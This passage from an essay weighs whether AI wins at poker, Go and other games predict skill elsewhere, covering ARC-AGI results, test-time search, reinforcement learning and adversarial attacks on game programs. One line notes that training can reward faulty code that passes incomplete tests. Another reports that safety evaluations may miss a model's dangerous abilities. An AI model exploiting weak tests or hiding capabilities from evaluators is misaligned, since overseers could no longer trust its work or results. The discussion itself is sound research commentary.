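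Chollet quotes the computer scientist Allen Newell, who wrote in 1973 that chess was known to involve planning, evaluation and several varieties of learning. Many people assumed that a program would need these general abilities to win. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, admirers hailed it as the first step of an AI revolution, according to Mitchell. Chollet concludes that researchers had learned how to build a chess program, and that neither the program nor the knowledge was useful beyond similar board games. Even go needed a different method from Deep Blue's search, which tries to consider every move. Plaat explains that go programs improved sharply only in 2006, with a method that samples moves at random. A program did not beat a top go professional in a full match until 2016.

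Watson, the IBM system that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, is the closest parallel to the claims about poker, because IBM tried to sell it for serious work. Mitchell quotes IBM's description of Watson as "a first step into cognitive systems, a new era of computing". An IBM executive said that it could read all the world's health-care texts in seconds. IBM built a health business around the name and sold much of it in 2022. The quiz win clearly did not guarantee a useful medical system, though the sale does not prove that the win meant nothing, since a business can fail for many reasons besides weak technology.

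These are only three cases, and sceptics remember them because they disappointed. The revolution that Deep Blue's admirers expected eventually came, mainly through language models trained on text, which owe little to Deep Blue or Watson. On this record, a famous win in a game is a poor guide to when AI will succeed elsewhere and by which technique.

### Systems that work out the rules themselves

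Newer game programs need fewer assumptions, but most of the ones they drop are not on the list of conditions. Obscuro and Ataraxos still need exact rules and a clear score, and Ataraxos also needs a fast simulator. The Hanabi program from Ataraxos's team shows that self-play can work when players' interests are not opposed. But Hanabi players all share one score, so they never have to argue about how to divide a gain.

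A stronger reply is based on language models, and its best evidence comes from tests that Chollet began. His 2019 paper introduced visual puzzles designed so that neither a system nor its developers could prepare for the particular tasks. Chollet later co-founded ARC Prize, which runs contests on harder versions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24% on the second version, ARC-AGI-2. A year later the best entry scored 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

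The third version, ARC-AGI-3, is more relevant to the list because it consists of small games with no stated rules or goal. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and the legal actions, and has to discover everything else by acting. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people needed on their first attempt. When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, the best language model scored 0.51%, and by July the best score was 7.78%.

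That month Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, gave existing models a better procedure. The model decides which parts of the grid are objects, writes its guess at the rules as a computer program, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and runs it to plan its next moves. This raised scores to about 99% on the public games. Those games are weaker evidence by Chollet's own standard, since developers can study them. But in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on non-public games, in a setup that let it keep its reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and that it too turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules. A model can score well without training on the games. Frieder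 (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reached 75.56 on the public leaderboard with an open model that learned about each game only through notes and files it wrote during play.

These results refute the claim that a system can handle a new task only if people first supply the rules, the goal, a simulator and a huge amount of practice. Much of the list still applies, however. ARC-AGI-3 gives the player the legal actions, and its games are puzzles with no opponent who hides information. They are also deterministic, so a rule the model has worked out stays true. In a negotiation, the other side may notice that a tactic is working and stop falling for it. ARC Prize itself says the test does not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

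The results also do not make a win at poker better evidence about other tasks, because the systems that succeeded were general language models, not descendants of Libratus. Even these models can be uneven. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's puzzlement that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics, did badly at simple puzzle games. Much of the trouble was that the official setup did not preserve the model's earlier reasoning, so the low score was a poor measure of what the model could do. Still, the model's success at very hard mathematics had not predicted that score.

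### What Chollet has revised

Chollet has changed his mind about language models in stages. In 2019 he thought that the deep-learning systems of the time were capable only of local generalization, but allowed that later ones might do better. When OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the original puzzles in December 2024, he called it "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models" (quoted in Willison 2024). Early the next month he added that passing such a simple test showed some fluid intelligence but not how much (also quoted in Willison 2024). In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet 2025), he still held that large-scale pretraining, in which a model learns from a vast body of text, had plateaued on true generalization. By September 2026, in a post that Chollet reviewed, ARC Prize was calling GPT-6 Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization", though it denied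 that the model had reached human-level generality.

Critics may suspect that no result would be enough, especially as ARC Prize is already preparing a fourth test, on the invention of new ideas. This is only partly fair, because ARC Prize said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove human-level generality, and Chollet has publicly raised his estimate of these systems as the scores came in.

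None of these revisions concerns game-playing programs or weakens his argument that skill at a single task known in advance is poor evidence of skill at others. But the argument could be wrong about language models, which do not have to train separately for each game. If the models that play poker best were also the best at unrelated strategic tasks, a poker score would be useful evidence of skill at those tasks.

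## The view that the methods carry over but the players do not

The methods view holds that the training and search methods behind the game results carry over to other tasks, although the programs do not. The best-known argument for this view draws on Noam Brown's career. After building Libratus and Pluribus with Sandholm, Brown worked on the Diplomacy program Cicero at Meta and then on reasoning models at OpenAI, which are language models that work through a problem at length before they answer. He argues for such models by citing the discovery of how much a poker program improves when it has time to compute before acting.

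### Twenty seconds of thinking

In a TED talk from October 2024, transcribed by VoiceTube, Brown starts with Claudico's defeat in 2015. Claudico had practised for about three months on thousands of processors and played almost a trillion hands, while its human opponents had played perhaps 10 million in their lives. But Claudico took about 10 milliseconds over a decision, however hard, and the humans sometimes took minutes. (This simplifies a little, since Claudico did compute a new strategy for the last betting round.)

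Brown then tested how much thinking time helped. He says that letting a program think for 20 seconds in a hand improved it as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. He had spent the first three years of his doctorate making poker programs 100 times larger, and at first he thought the result was a bug.

The figure is an extrapolation that Brown explained in an earlier talk at Stanford. "Size" means the number of groups the program sorts similar hands into. Using 100 times as many groups roughly halved exploitability, while adding search cut it about sevenfold. Brown extended the line for programs without search until it reached the level achieved with search.

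The data come from the 2017 paper on safe search, in which Brown and Sandholm tested three shortened forms of no-limit hold'em. The table shows exploitability in mbb/hand for the version of search that did best with 200 groups.

| Game | No search, 200 groups | No search, most groups tested | Search, 200 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three betting rounds | 684.6 | 345.5 (20,000 groups) | 113.3 |
| Two rounds, few bet options | 88.7 | 9.1 (30,000 groups) | 9.6 |
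| Two rounds, more bet options | 283.7 | 41.4 (30,000 groups) | 49.1 |

Brown's description fits the three-round game. If every hundredfold increase in groups halves exploitability, matching the search result in that game would take about 180,000 times as many groups, so 100,000 is a reasonable round number for the straight-line estimate.

The straight line is doubtful. The third round of that game has about 55 million possible card situations for each betting sequence. With 276,000 times as many groups, every situation would have its own strategy and exploitability should be close to zero, but the line gives about 107 mbb/hand. The real curve must therefore fall more steeply at some point, and the true multiple could be well below 100,000. In the two-round games, search with 200 groups did about as well as 30,000 groups without search, a multiple of only about 150, though that is still more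 than Brown had gained in three years of building larger programs.

### What search added to Libratus

Brown and Sandholm also measured how much search improved Libratus's performance against a real opponent. They used Baby Tartanian8, their earlier program, which had won the 2016 computer poker competition. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

| Version of Libratus | Result against Baby Tartanian8 (mbb/hand) |
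|---|---|
| Precomputed strategy alone | −8 ± 15 |
| Precomputed strategy without its least likely actions | 18 ± 21 |
| Nested search, using only bet sizes in Baby Tartanian8's abstraction | 59 ± 28 |
| Full nested search | 63 ± 28 |

Nested search, which re-solves the rest of the hand as the opponent bets, turned a narrow loss to Baby Tartanian8 into a large win. Full search improved the result by 71 mbb/hand over the precomputed strategy alone, with a margin of error of about 32 if the matches were independent. By comparison, Baby Tartanian8 had beaten its two strongest rivals by only 12 and 24 mbb/hand.

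Dropping unlikely actions is an easy fix that helps against an opponent that doesn't adapt, though it makes a program more predictable. Search added 45 mbb/hand over a version with this fix, with a margin of error of about 35, so it clearly helped, but by an uncertain amount. Libratus did almost as well when it used only bet sizes that Baby Tartanian8 had prepared for, so it did not win mainly by confusing its opponent with odd bets.

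A precomputed strategy has to cover every possible situation, although any one hand reaches only a few of them. By the third round, four of the five public cards and the earlier betting have been revealed, so a program that waits until then can devote all its computation to what could still happen. The results therefore suggested moving computation to the moment of decision, although search still used about half as much computing as the blueprint.

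Brown gives several reasons why poker researchers had neglected search. Search made experiments slower and more expensive, and the annual competition limited computing during play. Most researchers also expected search to help much less than it did.

Go shows a similar pattern. AlphaGo Zero was rated about 5,200 with search and 3,000 without it. Brown puts the superhuman level at about 3,600. By his rule of thumb, doubling a Go program's size and training adds about 120 points, so making up the roughly 2,000 points lost without search would take 17 doublings, again a factor of about 100,000.

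Extra thinking time has mattered less in other games. Brown cites a 2021 paper on board games in which ten times as much thinking was worth about ten times as much training. Search raised Ataraxos's Stratego rating by only 123 points, and the Generals.io program beat the best humans without any search. Thinking time often helps a great deal, but its value in one game is a poor predictor of its value in another.

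### From poker search to reasoning models

Brown was applying the idea to language models before OpenAI released any reasoning model. In February 2023, while still at Meta, he told the AI company Imbue's podcast (2023) that developers were scaling up training while the computing used for each answer stayed fixed. At Stanford he said that nobody yet had a general way to search, because the methods for poker and go were specific to those games.

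OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, offered a more general method. Before answering, o1 writes a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps in which it can try an approach, detect a mistake and start again. Results improve with thinking time, a finding that Sequoia Capital described as a new dimension for improving AI when introducing an interview with the o1 team.

Thinking times have since grown much longer. In *RL for LLMs*, slides for a Stanford course, Brown (2026) says that o1 worked for seconds and its successor, o3, for minutes. OpenAI's model that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad worked for hours, and by 2026 software that organizes a model's work could keep the model working for days or weeks.

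A principle carried over from poker, but the algorithm did not. Libratus looked for an approximate equilibrium in a game with known bets and payoffs, whereas a reasoning model has no list of legal moves and usually computes no equilibrium. Brown calls both "search" because he uses the word for any way of spending more computation to get a better result. Search in that sense clearly did carry over, but the idea is then so broad that little of it comes from poker.

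Thinking time also helps only a model that is already capable. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a 2025 interview, Brown said that adding reasoning to GPT-2 would have achieved almost nothing. In Web Directions' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*, he said the same of GPT-3, even with a budget of $10 million. Reasoning models therefore depended on years of training on text, which had nothing to do with poker.

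Brown warns that safety tests of newer models may miss dangerous abilities the models already have. He says the tests typically spend less than $100 on computing, while a determined government could easily spend $10 million.

### Learning from answers that a computer can check

Game programs and reasoning models also both use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. DeepNash and Ataraxos learned this way from the results of self-play. Reasoning models can learn the same way from problems whose answers a computer can check.

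Brown's slides use the example of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes 16 answers and a checker marks them. GRPO compares each mark with the group's average. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, before a rescaling step. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Regret in CFR similarly compares an action's result with the current strategy's average, but CFR can calculate it for actions the program did not take.

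As DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained, its accuracy and the length of its answers rose together, which suggests it was learning to use extra time. Just generating more answers can't raise accuracy as far. Google's Minerva model went from 33.6% to 50.3% on a mathematics test when researchers took its most common answer from many attempts, but the gains stopped before 100 attempts.

Like games, mathematics, coding and the search for software flaws suit this kind of training because a computer can check the results. It can compare an answer with the known solution, run a program against a set of tests, or try an attack on a copy of some software. Each attempt takes little computing power and does no harm, so a model can make millions of them. However, a faulty program can pass incomplete tests, and training will then reward the fault.

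Negotiation is harder to score. A computer can record the agreed price, but whether the deal was good depends on what the other side would have accepted, whether both sides keep their promises and whether they will want to deal with each other again. Practicing negotiation also requires a partner who reacts as a person would.

Brown denies that this kind of training helps only with tasks whose answers can be checked. He points to Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports, a task with no simple measure of success. The tool's popularity is evidence that reasoning models can be useful on such tasks, but it doesn't show that they improve as quickly on them as in mathematics.

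Brown is more doubtful about self-play. He told Latent Space that outside two-player zero-sum games, the strategy it leads to is no longer a useful way to play. A Diplomacy program that learned only from copies of itself would have no reason to communicate in English, so Cicero's developers used 50,000 human games. His account implies that self-play, the part of the poker method most closely tied to the theory of hidden-information games, is among the hardest to carry over.

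### General methods in hidden-information games

If the important methods are general, they should also work in hidden-information games without much special design. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues tested this in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025), which they presented at ICLR in April 2026.

Policy-gradient methods, a family that dates from the 1990s and now includes GRPO, improve a strategy in small steps in the direction that raises the expected score. Many researchers thought these methods unsuitable for hidden-information games because in self-play they can cycle through strategies, like a rock-paper-scissors player who keeps switching to beat the opponent's last choice.

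The team compared three general policy-gradient methods (PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent) with four algorithms built for these games:

- NFSP repeatedly learns a reply to the average of its earlier strategies.
- PSRO learns replies to an equilibrium mixture of its earlier strategies.
- ESCHER is a version of CFR for neural networks.
- R-NaD is the Regularized Nash Dynamics method behind DeepNash.

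They used five games. One was Liar's Dice, in which players bid on the total of both sides' hidden dice. The other four were based on tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex, both played on nine cells, with players unable to see each other's moves. Each of these two games had one version in which a player who picks an occupied cell chooses again, and one in which they lose their turn. The five games have between 6 million and 27 million decision points, yet the team's software can calculate exact exploitability in less than two minutes.

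The team tried 50 settings three times each for every combination of game and algorithm, then ran each of the five best settings ten more times from fresh starting points. The 7,000 training runs, of 10 million steps each, took more than 345,000 processor hours.

The general methods had the lowest exploitability overall, with little difference among them. NFSP and R-NaD came close to them or matched them in some cases. PSRO was mostly far behind, and ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. In direct matches, the general methods equalled or beat the specialized ones.

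Rudolph and colleagues expected this outcome and tuned the competing algorithms themselves, which is a reason for caution. However, they gave every algorithm the same number of trials and released their code. Four of the five games are similar, and other variants of the specialized algorithms or longer training might have done better. The result doesn't show that PPO could have beaten Libratus, because none of the systems searched during play and the comparison did not include the table-based CFR that Libratus used.

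The general methods also needed settings suited to these games. The team rewarded randomness more strongly than is usual in tasks without an opponent, following earlier work on magnetic mirror descent. A general algorithm can work well in these games, but its users still need to know that predictable play is dangerous.

Some theory supports the result. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first proof that a policy-gradient method can approach a form of equilibrium through self-play in such games. The equilibrium is for a game with an added penalty like the one used in DeepNash's training. "Best-iterate" means that the best strategy found along the way gets close to this equilibrium, though the last one may not.

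Kubicek and colleagues developed a program that learns in this way and continues training during a match, focusing on the current position. In Battleship, it won more than 80% of games against an opponent that did no extra training.

In MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* (2026), Eugene Vinitsky, one of Rudolph's co-authors, suggests that progress in these games means AI can also do better in military operations, trading and negotiation. His argument has the same weakness as the builders' original one, because all five games are two-player and zero-sum. The experiment better supports the claim that hidden information does not always require specialized learning algorithms. That supports the methods view, but makes techniques developed specifically for poker look less important.

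### Did poker lead to reasoning models?

Shared methods do not show that poker caused the later advances. Deep Blue already searched for minutes per move in 1997, and policy gradients are even older. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues showed that language models solve more problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps.

In Brown's account, poker played a limited role at OpenAI. He told Latent Space that he had expected reasoning models to take a long time, but OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever persuaded him it might not be so hard. The interviewers said Sutskever had worked on thinking time in 2021 in a project called GPT-Zero, but this is unconfirmed. Brown also recalls that many OpenAI researchers were interested in reinforcement learning mainly as a way to get more out of limited data. Reasoning models would probably have arrived without Libratus.

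Supporters of the methods view can reply that their view holds even if poker wasn't the cause. In *Parables on the Power of Planning in AI*, Brown (2024) describes games as a way to gain insights about algorithms that have wider applications. Poker gave Brown a reason to think language models would benefit from more computing per answer, and he said so publicly more than a year before o1.

This is one successful forecast, and he was wrong about how long it would take. Libratus also depended on card groups, opt-out payoffs and CFR, none of which has an obvious counterpart in o1. In 2017 it would have been hard to tell from the poker results alone which of Libratus's methods would matter elsewhere.

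### What the view predicts

The transfer view expects progress in both negotiation and security because both involve hidden information. The no-transfer view gives no reason to expect game results to predict progress in either. The methods view makes more specific predictions:

- AI should improve faster at finding software flaws than at negotiating, because a computer can check whether an attack works more easily than whether a deal was wise.
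- The best systems in both fields should be general models that benefit from reinforcement learning and thinking time, not adapted poker programs.
- A language model's poker results should be a poor guide to its other abilities, since a model can learn to reason well about mathematics or code without having practised poker.

This view would be less plausible if AI systems improved rapidly at negotiation without any reliable way to score practice deals, or if extra thinking time turned out to make little difference to capable models on security tasks.

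## Is a superhuman player also hard to exploit?

A match shows how a program does against people who are trying to play well. In security or business, an adversary needs only one weakness and can use it repeatedly. A program that stops 99% of the intrusion methods in a test would do well against intruders who choose a method at random, but very badly against one who discovers the other 1%. The transfer view therefore holds only if superhuman players are hard to exploit as well as hard to beat in an ordinary match. On the no-transfer view, practice makes a program good only at the kind of play it meets in practice, so superhuman players should have hidden weaknesses.

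To test whether a strong program is hard to exploit, researchers have built opponents designed only to beat that program. In poker and Go, simple opponents of this kind have beaten very strong programs.

### A simple attacker in poker

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, by Lisý and Bowling, describes an attack called local best response. The attacker can look up what the program would do with each of the 1,326 possible hands. At the start of each deal, it treats all the program's possible hands as equally likely. After each action by the program, it raises the probability of the hands that would have led to that action, so it always has the exact probability of each hand the program could hold. It then chooses its own action using a very crude forecast, which assumes that the program may fold immediately but that otherwise nobody bets again.

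Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and the attacker would win 30% of the time if both players checked to the end. Checking is then worth 30 chips. If the program would fold 60% of its hands to a bet of 100, and the attacker would beat the remaining hands 20% of the time, betting is worth

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (0.2 × 200 − 0.8 × 100) = 44 chips,

so the attacker bets. It has no plan for the rest of the hand.

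Lisý and Bowling ran this attacker against four programs from the annual computer poker competition. The table shows how much it won, in mbb/hand.

| Program | Attacker can only call or fold | Attacker can also bet from the third round on |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 3,302 |

A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/hand, less than a quarter of what each of the four programs lost to the attacker. Even an attacker that never bet won at least eight times as much per hand as a good professional does. By contrast, the top three programs of 2016 beat one another by less than 24 mbb/hand. Competition results were also a poor guide to exploitability, since Slumbot beat Act1 but lost more to the attacker.

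The two Hyperborean programs lost about as much when the attacker used only bet sizes they were built to handle. Most of their weakness therefore came from treating similar hands as identical, not from rounding unfamiliar bets.

These figures are lower limits, and a poor attack can fall far short of the most a player could lose. When the attacker could bet from the first round, it won only 763 mbb/hand from Slumbot because it made large bets too early. It won five times as much from the same Slumbot when it had to wait until the third round to bet.

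### Mistakes that a fixed opponent misses

Programs this exploitable could still do well in competitions because their opponents were not looking for their mistakes. Some mistakes lose chips only if the opponent adapts to them.

In the earlier bluffing game, the pot holds 100 chips and the bettor has the winning hand half the time. A bettor who always checks makes a value mistake. Against an equilibrium caller, who calls half the time, betting a winning hand earns 150 chips on average, while checking it earns 100. Always checking therefore lowers the bettor's average from 75 chips per hand to 50, even if the caller doesn't notice the mistake.

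A bettor who bets every winning hand but never bluffs makes a frequency mistake, but still earns 75 chips against the equilibrium caller. Those earnings fall to 50 only if the caller notices and starts folding. The two bettors are equally exploitable, but a match against a fixed equilibrium player reveals only the other bettor's mistake.

Provost and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark detects only value mistakes, because GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents. They hope to add an opponent that does. Language models play poker predictably, so they may do much worse against an adaptive opponent than they do on the current benchmark.

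*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) reports both a match result and the exploitability of a program trained by a standard reinforcement-learning method to play Leduc hold'em, a research game with a six-card deck. The program lost 0.72 chips per game to a near-equilibrium opponent. A perfect attacker would have won about 2.39 per game, slightly more than it would win from a player who acts at random. The match result therefore understated the program's exploitability by about 70%.

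Changes that improve a program's match results can also make it more exploitable. Dropping a strategy's least likely actions is one example, and Brown and Sandholm left this step out of Libratus for the last two betting rounds.

Departing from equilibrium play to exploit opponents who take certain actions too often or too rarely is risky, but the risk can be small. *SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) limited how far its program could move from an equilibrium strategy over a session. In Leduc hold'em, the program gained nearly six times as much by adapting to weak opponents as it lost against the opponent best able to exploit it.

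### How exploitable was Libratus?

The programs that Lisý and Bowling attacked had computed their strategies in advance, while Libratus searched during play. The table gives exploitability, in mbb/hand, from Brown and Sandholm's tests of search on small poker games. In the last row, the opponent could use a bet size missing from the program's abstraction.

| Test game | No search | Unsafe search | Safe search |
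|---|---|---|---|
| Two-round hold'em, smaller version | 91 | 6 | 23 |
| Two-round hold'em, larger version | 41 | 397 | 10 |
| Three-round hold'em | 346 | 79 | 73 |
| Small game with a missing bet size | 1,465 | 148 | 119 |

Safe search helped in every case, but 119 mbb/hand is more than twice what a strong professional usually wins, so the improved program was still quite exploitable.

Nobody knows how exploitable Libratus was in the full game. Brown and Sandholm's theorem limits the exploitability that search errors can add, but not the weaknesses of the blueprint, which Libratus mostly followed in the first two rounds.

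DeepStack has a similar gap between theory and practice. Moravčík and colleagues proved that its exploitability is less than

k₁ε + k₂/√T,

where ε is the largest error in the neural network's estimates, T is the number of CFR rounds in each calculation, and k₁ and k₂ depend on the game. Better estimates and longer calculations would therefore bring it as close to equilibrium as anyone liked. To play at human speed, however, DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes, and they state that this voids the guarantee. They still found it substantially harder to exploit than the older, abstraction-based programs.

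### Beating a superhuman Go program

The most thorough attacks on a superhuman program come from Go, a game with no hidden information. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play and searches before each move.

Their attacker trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could use KataGo's neural network to evaluate any position but had no access to the network's internals. When the attacker searched, it used that network to predict KataGo's replies. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo because an attacker that always loses learns very little.

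The first attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game too soon, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search. The team blocked this trick with a simple rule and trained a second attacker. This one lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe, and then captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture.

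The second attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. It won 97% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a level of search at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware, the attacker won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

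The attacker was weak enough at Go that amateurs could beat it. Its strategy also worked without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it by studying the attacker's games, then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

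Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker against their own Go program, which was modelled on AlphaZero. According to Wang and colleagues, the attacker won 90% of games when the program used no search and 65% when it used a moderate amount of search.

KataGo shows that people can use a program for years without finding a large weakness in it. It came out in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals have used it, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had previously exploited these weaknesses. Libratus faced four professionals for 20 days, and Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer. Both tests gave the humans a real chance to adapt. Sokota and colleagues report that Vincent de Boer, the former Stratego world champion, considered it a large handicap for Ataraxos that Niemeijer could adjust while the program could not. But a few weeks of play still can't rule out a weakness as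 large as KataGo's.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting a small fraction of its practice games from positions typical of the second attack. The original attacker lost all 50 games against one later version. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against that version with a variant of the same strategy.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was training against more of the known attacks, which later versions of KataGo had already received. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness in a copy of KataGo, and the copy was then trained against it. The third was a new Go program built with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's weaknesses came from its network design.

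| Defence | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on known attacks, to December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on known attacks, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, against the last round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, against a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

None of the defences held. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring of stones that a human would find similar and easy to avoid. The 91% result came from an unrelated trick. Because the program with a different network had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only copies of itself may never reach the positions that would expose its misjudgement.

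The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games won only 4% when its target examined 4,096 positions per move. Defending against known attacks also takes relatively little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them. But a defender who can counter only known attacks is still vulnerable to new ones.

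### Does equilibrium play solve the problem?

Defenders of poker programs can reply that a Go program is the wrong test. In a two-player zero-sum game, an exact equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Poker researchers have aimed for such a strategy from the start. KataGo learned to beat copies of itself, and nobody checked how it would do against the worst possible opponent. Wang and colleagues themselves suggest that CFR, or the method behind DeepNash, might be more robust.

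Cepheus achieves the guarantee in practice. It plays fixed-bet hold'em with an exploitability of about 1 mbb/hand. Its training updated every decision point in the game more than 1,500 times, so an attacker cannot find a position that it has not explored.

The reply is weaker for larger games. Perfect play in Go would also be unexploitable, and idealized forms of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium. KataGo was still exploitable because its network had to generalize from the positions in its training data. DeepNash and Ataraxos also rely on neural networks trained on only a tiny fraction of their game's possible positions, so a sound training method does not rule out similar blind spots.

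Evidence from another hidden-information game suggests that search makes a player harder to exploit. Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, studied Legends of Code and Magic, a card game designed for AI competitions. The reigning champion program, ByteRL, does not search, and when Rubin repeated a published attack on it, the trained attacker won about 90% of games. Rubin's own program samples possible cards for the opponent and searches as if those cards were visible, a method with no guarantee against exploitation. The same kind of attacker won 62% and 69% of games against two versions of this program.

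In ordinary play, Rubin's program won about 50% to 60% of its games against ByteRL, depending on its settings and how much it knew about the opponent's deck, so a match between them would not have revealed most of the difference in how exploitable they were. But an attacker that wins 62% of games has found a serious weakness. The version that sampled 64 possible sets of cards per move did worse against its attacker than the version that sampled 16, so more search did not always make the program harder to exploit.

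Search does not always help a strategy that is already good. In two small games, Kubicek and colleagues found that a standard form of safe search seemed to make their best strategies slightly more exploitable, even with extra computing time. They note that training during play is noisy.

### Where the guarantee ends

Even a perfect equilibrium strategy is safe only under the conditions of the theorem, one of which is that there are just two players. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays them a chip each. Choosing at random is an equilibrium, and everyone breaks even on average. But if two of them agree to always choose heads, the third, still choosing at random, differs from them half the time and loses an average of one chip per round. The colluders don't need to find any mistake in the third player's strategy. Pluribus won at six-player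 poker, but it had no guarantee of safety.

The payoffs used to compute the strategy must also be right. In the bluffing game, suppose the caller thinks the pot holds 100 chips when it holds 200. Even if the caller solves the game correctly for a 100-chip pot, they will call a 100-chip bet half the time instead of two thirds of the time, and each bluff will earn 50 chips on average.

The guarantee also fails if the opponent can make a move that the model leaves out. Lisý and Bowling tested a program that considered every hand separately but had prepared for only two bet sizes, pot-sized and all-in. An ideal attacker limited to those sizes could win 90 mbb/hand. Local best response won 2,403 mbb/hand when it could use other sizes. A better way of rounding the bets lowered this only to about 1,981.

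### How to test a particular system

When a game is small enough, a computer can calculate a program's exploitability exactly. For larger games, the best available test is to freeze the program and train attackers against it until they stop improving. The frozen copy should search as much as it would in real use, since the success of the Go attacks depended heavily on how much the target program searched. In Rubin's tests, the program searched far less than the competition's time limit would allow.

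Testing a player against only one type of attacker can miss weaknesses. Timbers and colleagues compared local best response with a trained attacker on simple poker players whose exploitability they knew exactly. The trained attacker won 99% of the possible amount against a player who acts at random, but only 69% against one who always calls. Local best response won 65% against the random player and 99% against the one who always calls. Testing attackers on players whose exploitability is known gives some idea of what the attackers are likely to miss.

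How hard a weakness is to find and exploit also matters. Timbers and colleagues point out that, by the usual measure, a chess program with one obscure losing line is as exploitable as one that always resigns. Tseng and colleagues therefore propose measuring how much computing an attacker needs and how much better the program resists attack when it computes for longer. They also propose checking whether anyone can lead it into game-losing blunders that a human would avoid.

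Most claims of superhuman play rest on other evidence. Straka and colleagues, for example, base theirs on match results and rankings. Their Generals.io program won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games over two months without changing its strategy. This shows that human players found no reliable way to beat it in that time, but the program never faced an opponent trained to beat it.

Researchers can now test how exploitable at least one leading poker program is by training an attacker against it. Provost and colleagues say that GTO Wizard AI has "close to zero exploitability", and their public interface lets other researchers' programs play against it. An attacker trained through that interface could disprove the claim. If the attacker failed, the claim would be more credible, though a better attacker might still succeed.

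## Does skill at poker track other skills in language models?

Libratus can't draft a contract or look for flaws in software, so its win over professionals can't show whether poker skill goes with other skills. Language models make this testable, because the same model can play poker, bargain, solve mathematics problems and write code. The transfer view predicts that the models that play poker best will also tend to be the best at other strategic tasks, and that training a model on poker will improve it at those tasks.

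### Language models against a poker program

In March 2026 Provost and colleagues published results for 13 language models that each played 5,000 hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, their company's near-equilibrium program. Each model received a written account of the hand so far and had to give its reasons and an action, without a calculator, solver or other tool. The table shows some of the results, corrected for luck with AIVAT, with simple strategies for comparison.

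| Player | Result (bb/100) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −16.0 ± 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −17.8 ± 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 8.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 ± 4.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −41.4 ± 12.5 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 ± 15.1 |
| Always folding | −64.6 ± 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | −64.9 ± 15.0 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 ± 25.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −189.7 ± 15.3 |
| Random actions | −284.9 ± 30.0 |

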